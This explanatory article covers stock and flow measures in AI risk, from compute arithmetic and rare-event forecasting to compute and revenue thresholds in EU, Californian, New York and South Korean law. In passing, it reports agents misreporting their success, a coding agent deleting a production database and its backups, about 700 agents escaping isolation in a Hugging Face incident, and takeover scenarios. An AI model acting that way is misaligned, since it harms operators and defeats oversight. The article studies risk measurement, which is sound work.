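# Stock and flow quantities in AI risk metrics and governance thresholds

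## What are stock and flow quantities, and which AI measures are which?

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and builds up over time, such as the water in a bath. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the litres of water entering the bath each minute. AI measures include both. The number of AI chips installed worldwide on a given date is a stock, as is the total computation used to train a model. The amount of text a model writes in a day is a flow, as is the number of people who use it in a month. Most laws on advanced AI take effect when a stock, usually training computation, passes a set figure, but much of the harm AI could do also depends on how heavily people use it, which is a flow.

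### How a stock relates to its flows

Suppose a bath holds 60 litres, the tap adds 8 litres a minute and the drain removes 3. Ten minutes later the bath holds 60 + 80 − 30 = 110 litres. In general:

stock now = earlier stock + inflow over the period − outflow over the period

The words "over the period" are needed because a flow in litres per minute has to run for some length of time before it gives an amount in litres that can be added to the stock. Turning the tap down from 8 litres a minute to 5 cuts the inflow by more than a third, but the water keeps rising because the inflow is still greater than the outflow of 3 litres a minute. Similarly, the total carbon dioxide in the air can keep rising while yearly emissions fall, until emissions drop to the rate at which oceans and plants take up the gas.

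Accountants have long separated stocks from flows. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one date, and a profit and loss statement lists what it earned and spent during a year. The engineer Jay Forrester built the field of system dynamics on the same distinction. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) traces the field's founding to his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. Some of the AI measures below are ratios that are neither stocks nor flows, so the claim in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) that every system consists only of stocks and flows is too strong for them.

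Educated people often confuse stocks with flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All had taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, which is when the two lines cross and departures begin to exceed arrivals, and only 31% could say when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures, which is the peak of the net flow rather than of the stock.

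Cronin and colleagues tested whether changing the presentation or adding an incentive would prevent the failure. They shortened the graph, replaced it with bars, a table or plain sentences, changed the store to a bathtub, and let students go home early for correct answers. None of these changes reliably helped. In one trial, 37 undergraduates were told that ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left, and had to write down how many were inside after each minute. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. In the last experiment, 282 students drew the path of the stock under a graph of its flows. About 46% drew it wrongly, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows the correlation heuristic.

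Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble comes from reading graphs. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015), in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats*, tested 107 people and found that most reached the right answer when the problem was presented in words. Cronin's own version in sentences did no better than the table (47% and 42% correct on the two stock questions), but it consisted of 24 numbers written out as prose, which is hard to read. Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *'Out into space?'*, interviewed ten Swedish students of engineering mathematics about carbon dioxide. Eight eventually balanced emissions against uptake correctly, but several students drew tons and tons per year in one diagram without noticing that the units differed. With only ten hand-picked students, the study cannot show how common this error is, but it is easy to repeat with AI, where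 the units of a total and of a rate look almost alike.

### Building and running a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values, which are called weights. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This happens over trillions of tokens. The first large run, on general data, is called pre-training. Post-training comes next and can include fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The result is a file of weights. Inference is running the finished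 model to get answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a long task with little supervision. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one running copy of an agent.

Researchers measure computing work, or compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the operations used to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing a model's weights, but there is no agreed standard for what to count. According to the article, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, while some laws count more.

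### The measures by unit

The unit usually settles which kind of measure one is looking at.

| Measure | Usual unit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Stock |
| Parameters | a plain number | Stock, though the designer sets it in advance |
| Weights | a file, in bytes | Stock |
| Installed chips | chips, or equivalents of one standard chip | Stock |
| Peak speed of a data center | FLOP/s | Capacity |
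| Inference compute in total | FLOP per day | Flow |
| Inference compute per task | FLOP per task | Neither: a cost per unit of work |
| Tokens | tokens in a training set; tokens per day in use | Stock in the set, flow in use |
| Users | people per month | Flow |
| Revenue | dollars per year | Flow |
| Work by agents | agent-hours per month | Flow |
| Speed of capability growth | index points per year | Flow |

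Monthly user counts cannot be added together to get a yearly count, because someone who uses a chatbot in both January and February is still one person. Agent-hours resemble kilowatt-hours. The number of agents at work at a given moment is a level, and multiplying it by time gives an amount of work, which is a flow when stated per month.

Companies often report revenue as an annual rate measured over a much shorter period. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the annualized revenue of the developer Anthropic rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The $30 billion was the annual rate at the end of the quarter, not the amount customers had paid. Even three full months at that rate would have brought in only $7.5 billion.

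Capability growth fits the stock and flow distinction least neatly, because capability can't be counted the way chips can. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Globaia explains in notes to a chart of the index that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Those two models were released about fourteen months apart, so the frontier rose by roughly 17 points a year. Although the score doesn't count units of anything, its value at a given date behaves like a stock, and the points gained per year behave like the net inflow.

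### A worked example

Two rules of thumb estimate FLOP from a model's size and the amount of text it processes. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters, because each one takes part in a multiplication and an addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many models is only some of the total. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each active parameter and token, two operations go into making the prediction and four into working out how the weight should change. Both rules leave out some computation, notably the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones in a very long text.

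Training a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters on 1.67 × 10¹³ (16.7 trillion) tokens uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a large training run, but the largest of known size that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about fifty times as much compute.

The finished model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so inference matches the 10²⁵ FLOP used in training after 5 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 50 days at 10¹² tokens a day. Training uses 6N FLOP per token and inference uses 2N, so inference compute overtakes training compute once a model of any size has handled three times as many tokens as it trained on.

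After a year at the same daily rate, inference has used 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training compute is still 10²⁵ FLOP, because it doesn't depend on how much the model is used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states that inference at scale can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The example model would need far heavier use to get there, since at 10¹² tokens a day, inference takes almost fourteen years to reach even a hundred times the training compute.

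### Capacity limits a flow

Capacity is the largest flow that a stock of equipment can produce. It has the unit of a flow, FLOP/s, but like a stock it exists at a given moment, even when the machines are idle.

Suppose a data center holds 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, for a total capacity of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, but at 40% of it, the data center would train the example model in 29 days. Serving 10¹² tokens a day would need an average of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 23% of the peak. An inspector who counted the chips could work out the maximum rate of either job, but not which one the owner was running.

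Global figures have the same limits. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip. But buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. These totals add up peak speeds from specification sheets, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy for real performance.

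As a proxy, computing capacity can greatly understate growth in the capacity to run agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The size of a capacity therefore depends partly on which flow it is meant to produce. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the capacity to run agents directly. It replays recorded coding work on a system and finds how many agents the system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power.

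Readers can easily make the department-store mistake, confusing a flow with a stock, when they see a growth rate. "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", which Epoch AI published in October 2026, describes the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That is an inflow, but the word "new" is easy to miss. This confusion has done little harm so far, because a stock whose inflow grows exponentially eventually grows at the same rate. Cronin and colleagues call that match an accident that ends with any departure from exponential growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year were added during it. If sales in 2026 had only matched those of 2025, the stock would still have grown by two-thirds.

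### Inference compute per task and in total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses "inference compute" to mean the operations behind a single response, while other writers mean all the compute a company or the world uses to run models. Inference compute can be smaller than training compute in the first sense and larger in the second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a training run needs far more compute than a single inference, but that most AI compute still went to inference because there were so many requests.

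With the example model, a 500-token answer uses 10¹⁴ FLOP. An agent that processes 5 million tokens on a long assignment uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Two billion short answers a day and 200,000 long assignments a day both total 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the daily total alone doesn't distinguish a model that chats with many people from one that does long assignments for a few customers. Compute per task doesn't indicate how many tasks the model performs, but it is relevant to the quality of the results, since developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute on each one.

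### Running a model does not use up its weights

Unlike driving a car, which uses up fuel, running or copying a model leaves its weights unchanged. The outflow in the equation for this stock therefore stays at zero however heavily the model is used. Sastry and colleagues describe trained models as non-rivalrous goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Chips are rivalrous because nobody else can use the computing time that a job takes up.

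This makes training compute awkward to add up across copies. If a developer makes a thousand copies of the example model, the total training compute is still 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁸. The copies' inference does add up, and it needs chips. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in an hour. Leaving aside the text that agents read, 10¹² tokens a day is then about 5.6 million agent-hours, or about 230,000 agents working around the clock. A thief who copied the weights would get the full result of the training in one download, but would still need a data center to run 230,000 agents.

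## Which harms depend on what a model can do, and which on how much it is used?

Some harms need only a single use of a capable enough model, while others grow with every hour the model runs. A simple risk formula keeps the two influences apart:

expected harm per period = exposure × probability of harm per use × severity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm in the period, such as agent-hours per month, and severity is the average size of the harm when it happens. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that safety engineers usually define risk by probability and severity alone. Multiplying by exposure turns this risk per use into a flow of harm. If customers run agents for 2 million hours a month, each hour carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, and such an error costs $500,000, the expected harm is $1 million a month.

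A model's capability mainly affects the probability and severity of harm, while use sets exposure. Greater capability can push probability and severity in opposite directions. A better agent may make fewer mistakes per hour, but its owner may trust it with bigger jobs, where each mistake does more damage. Moving an agent from a test database to a live one raises severity without changing the model's weights. For this reason, *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk over time, treats risk as something that changes with the conditions of deployment, not as a fixed property of a model. The terms also affect one another over time, since capable models attract more users and developers can use their models to build better ones.

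AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't account for how much a model is used. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that they set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the actual risk. Under such a threshold, a company would treat a model with a thousand customers the same as an equally capable one with a billion. Whether that is a mistake depends on the kind of harm.

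### Four patterns of harm

Helping someone make a biological weapon takes only one use of a capable model. Exposure here counts only requests from people who want such a weapon and could carry out the instructions, so a million extra requests for recipes or homework help don't increase it. Once an attacker has a working answer, more answers add little. The amount of use still matters to the extent that attackers can keep trying, but repeated attempts can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

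The number of errors agents make, by contrast, grows in proportion to use. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental software company, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent had not checked whether the storage it was deleting was shared with the live system. Estimating how often agents fail requires data from many sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions and reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. At that rate, a company that runs 100,000 sessions a month should expect about 2,000 such cases, and twice as many if it doubles its use.

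*SWE-chat* (2026) counts the security weaknesses that an automatic scanner found in new code. When people left the writing entirely to an agent, each 1,000 added lines introduced 0.47 weaknesses and removed 0.08 old ones. When people wrote alone, each 1,000 lines introduced 0.12 and removed 0.04. At these rates, ten million added lines would produce a net increase of about 3,900 weaknesses if agents wrote them and 800 if people did. Part of this gap may arise because people give agents different kinds of projects from those they write themselves. Agents also write much faster, which raises exposure further.

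Dependence on AI and shifts in public opinion accumulate over time. Suppose a chatbot leaves another 10,000 people unable to do their jobs without it each month, and 5% of those affected relearn their skills each month. The number affected levels off at 200,000, when as many people relearn their skills as become dependent. If use then halves, so that only 5,000 people become dependent each month, about 154,000 will still be affected a year later. The risk formula gives the inflow of new cases, but the harm to society depends on the stock, which reflects years of past use. Public opinion could follow the same course if a popular chatbot pushed people in one direction faster than other influences pulled them back.

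The theft or release of a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer can't withdraw copies that others hold, repair their safeguards or see what people do with them. The chance of theft depends mostly on how long the weights exist, how many places they are stored in and how well the developer guards them. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, it is about 5% over five years, however much the model is used. Heavy use can raise the yearly chance indirectly, because a popular model runs in more data centers, each of which needs a copy. After a theft, the weights can cause any of the other harms, and nobody can measure how much they are used.

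### From a small chance per hour to a likely event

Suppose each agent-hour carries a probability p of some serious event, and what happens in one hour has no bearing on the next. The chance that n hours pass without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, the results are:

| Agent-hours | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
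|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 4.6 million | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

One event occurs per million agent-hours on average, but the chance of at least one in a given million is only 63%, because some periods of that length have two or more events and others have none. The example model that writes 10¹² tokens a day does about 5.6 million agent-hours daily, so its chance of at least one event would pass 99% in about 20 hours.

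For agents' errors, the expected number matters most, and it keeps rising with use. For an irreversible event, such as an agent releasing model weights, the chance of it happening at least once matters more, and that chance can't rise much once it is near 100%. Cutting use from a billion agent-hours to 10 million would prevent 99% of the errors but leave the irreversible event almost certain. To get the chance of that event below 10%, the developer would have to stop at about 100,000 hours at this error rate or reduce the risk per hour.

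By the same arithmetic, if the true rate were 10⁻⁶ per hour, a test of a million hours would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that needs about 3 million hours of testing without an event.

### When events are linked or safeguards improve

Copies of a model share the same weights, and often the same software, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose agents work in groups of 1,000, and in any hour either every agent in a group fails because of a bad update or none do. If the average rate is still 10⁻⁶ per agent-hour, a million agent-hours contain 1,000 group-hours, and the chance that any group fails is only 0.1%, but a failure produces a thousand errors at once. The expected number of errors is one whether agents fail independently or in groups, but a hospital that could repair one error might be unable to cope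 with a thousand in an hour.

Agents can also act together, so a rate measured on single agents may not reflect what a group can do. In a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 700 OpenAI agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them and pursued goals that none could have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

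Uncertainty about the rate also makes events correlated. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that causes an average of two events per million hours, and otherwise it never fails this way, the average rate is again 10⁻⁶ per hour. But the chance of at least one event in a million hours is 43%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 10⁻⁶, because the model may have no flaw at all.

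If people learn from failures, the rate falls as experience grows. Suppose engineers halve it after every million agent-hours. If one event is expected in the first million hours, 0.5 are expected in the second and 0.25 in the third, and the expected total never exceeds 2 however long the agents run. The chance of ever having an event stays below 87%, and most of that risk comes early. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) attributes 27 of the 199 incidents it examines to powerful actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Developers can learn from such failures, for example by adding a confirmation step after an agent deletes a database. But this approach works only if people notice the early failures and survive them, so it is poorly suited to biological weapons.

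Rates can also rise. Users find new tasks for a model, attackers find new methods, and each new model brings its own faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system's instructions may explain some of the variation, but they also show that a rate can change while the weights stay the same.

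### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A safety test may use a thousand queries, while popular models receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behavior at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one. Their method relies on a language model giving varying answers to the same query. A query that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries looks safe if a tester asks it once, but it still has a measurable chance of drawing that answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability.

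Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set, then look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and they assume it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. That gives about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they transform the ten highest probabilities with −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, predicts a line like this under fairly general conditions.

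From the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of n queries, one can calculate the chance that at least one produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. The result can be high even when each probability is low, so an attacker with enough attempts may succeed without finding a method that works reliably.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to draw out instructions for making it. They then used as few as 100 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share was 86% for misuse. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler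 statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the tests measured the chance of a model producing one particular harmful sentence, because measuring whether answers were useful would have required far more sampling. A smaller test that sampled full answers had a smaller average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

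The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue that far but did not test it. They also did not test what happens when people change how they use the model, which attackers are the most likely to do.

Williams and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to real use. They took old ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the model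 they forecast before looking at its real results, the method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though it did better where rates had changed by half or more. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Newer methods deliberately search for rare failures, then correct their estimates for the skewed sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model deliberately made less safe, and uses 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ for a given query. The same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The estimates still depend on which queries the tester chooses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language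 Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

### Rates per mile, per flight hour and per reactor-year

Other industries have long measured harm per unit of exposure. On US roads, about 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles. US aviation regulators expect designers to show that a failure that could destroy an airliner will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

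Only the road figure is a direct count. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, so officials can compare one year with the next and see whether a new rule has helped. The aviation figure is a design target. Confirming it by observation would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 50 years for a fleet that flies 60 million hours a year, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can test.

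A rate is uncertain when it is based on few events, as with reactor meltdowns. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled cooling at all three. Counting accidents instead of cores gives one per 6,700 reactor-years, and one accident more or fewer would change that rate by a third.

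The best unit also depends on the harm. Miles and flight hours measure use, while reactor-years measure how long reactors have been in operation, regardless of how much electricity they produce. For agents' errors, the natural counterpart of flight hours is agent-hours. For theft of weights, a better unit would be one year of storing a copy at one site, because the weights can be stolen even when the model is not in use.

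There are many reports of AI incidents but few matching counts of how much the systems were used. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents. Of the 336 in which an agent built on generative AI took some action, 81 (24%) caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that this share depends on which events people reported and collected, and that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates. Calculating those would require knowing how many hours the agents had worked without incident.

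Better records would solve this for coding errors, which happen every day, but not for an AI-assisted pandemic. A count of zero fits both a true rate of zero and a rate that makes the first event likely next year. Past experience is also a weaker guide in AI than in aviation, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades while AI developers replace their models within months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that analysts may have to rely on structured expert judgement for severe risks with little or no history, but adds that the limits of such judgement for advanced AI remain underexplored.

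### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The distinction between a single event and a slow build-up also applies to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the two kinds decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its own goal. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse.

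Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative harm with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI-made propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have worn down trust and public order. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response. No single AI system in the scenario could have ended civilization. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

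Accumulated damage is a stock that rises whenever new disruptions arrive faster than society repairs them. Kasirzadeh argues that the damage also weakens society's ability to repair, so the outflow shrinks as the stock grows. Even a steady flow of disruptions could then do more damage each year, and cutting the flow late might not reverse it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can reach everywhere, but it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery, because most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges the complexity and calls for better monitoring and simulation, but does not say where the critical thresholds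 lie. Without an estimate of those thresholds or of how fast societies recover, nobody can yet say how close the world is to collapse by the accumulative path.

Kasirzadeh proposes central control for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. For accumulative risks, a network of bodies would monitor separate sectors and share data. Central control could begin with a short list of the most capable models. The monitoring bodies would need to know how heavily banks, schools and news sites use AI, including models far too weak to be on that list.

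## Which quantities do AI laws count?

The laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to single out a small group of powerful models. Most add a second test, often a flow such as last year's revenue or the number of daily users. With a flow test added, a law covers more developers than compute alone would if meeting either test is enough, and fewer if both are required.

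### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for general-purpose models and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy that includes the July 2026 amendments, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

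This trigger has no date or period, so a model that crosses the threshold stays above it however few people use it. The model in the earlier worked example used an estimated 1.002 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 0.2% over the threshold. That margin is much smaller than the error in the rule of thumb used to estimate the figure.

Compute is a proxy here for capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and describes compute as one relevant approximation. A provider can therefore contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. Evidence that few people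 use the model would not seem to meet that standard.

One practical advantage of a stock such as training compute is that developers can know in advance that a model will meet the threshold, whereas they can't plan a user count in the same way. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* states that a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The recital's reasoning is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front.

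The Commission's power to designate models itself is where use enters the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
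- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The first three overlap, because training compute depends on both parameters and tokens. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact due to its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That is a low threshold in an economy with more than 30 million businesses. The annex gives no number for end-users.

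Both user criteria measure a stock of registered accounts, even though they look like measures of flow. A business that signed up in 2025 and never came back still counts in 2026, and one that sends a million requests a day counts no more than one that sends ten. The counts also exclude people who use the model through another company's app or who download published weights and run them privately.

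The presumption about business users is also weaker than the one about compute. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is in the systemic-risk class unless the provider rebuts the presumption. Passing 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria and has no legal effect until the Commission acts. However, *Recital 111* treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high capability, so the Commission could in principle designate a fairly weak model used by a very large number of businesses.

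These rules are fully in operation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes it necessary, and the figure in the July 2026 text is still 10²⁵.

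### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, including those the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The example model is therefore in the EU's class but not in California's. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, so the threshold can apply to a planned stock as well as an actual one.

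Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report.

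A developer's revenue counts under the law only once the calendar year has ended. Suppose a developer earns $10 million in January 2026 and its revenue grows by 20% a month. It earns $396 million in 2026, so it doesn't count as large in 2027. It earns $3.5 billion in 2027 and becomes large on 1 January 2028, when it is already earning more than $660 million a month.

SB 53 also refers to developers' internal use of their models but doesn't measure it. A large developer's framework must cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but the law gives no figure for "extensively". The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The summary doesn't have to state how many agents the developer runs or for how long.

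The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident", so it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If agents made 10,000 unrelated errors costing $500,000 each, none of the $5 billion total would count. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but developers don't have to report hours or tokens, so readers won't be able to calculate an incident rate.

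California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department's instructions show that the revenue test is meant to pick out "well-resourced" developers. Legislators chose revenue as a sign of who can afford the paperwork, and it tracks use only as a side effect.

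### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined large developers by compute, a stock. An amendment replaced this with California's test based on revenue, a flow, to decide who bears the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*.

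The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, copies California's two tests almost word for word, including the reference to the preceding calendar year, but the duties differ more. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the oversight office. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a developer's revenue determines both whether it can be fined and whether it has to publish a framework.

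The Act covers models that a company has developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, including models that never leave the company. It doesn't cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company could therefore offer another firm's frontier model to a hundred million people, earn billions from it and have no duties under the Act. The original developer would have those duties, but might know little about how that company's customers use the model.

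### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which took effect on 22 January 2026, use stocks and flows for different purposes. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three criteria for these models: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The guide joins the criteria with "and", so compute alone is not enough. The third criterion leaves some room to argue about how widely people use the model.

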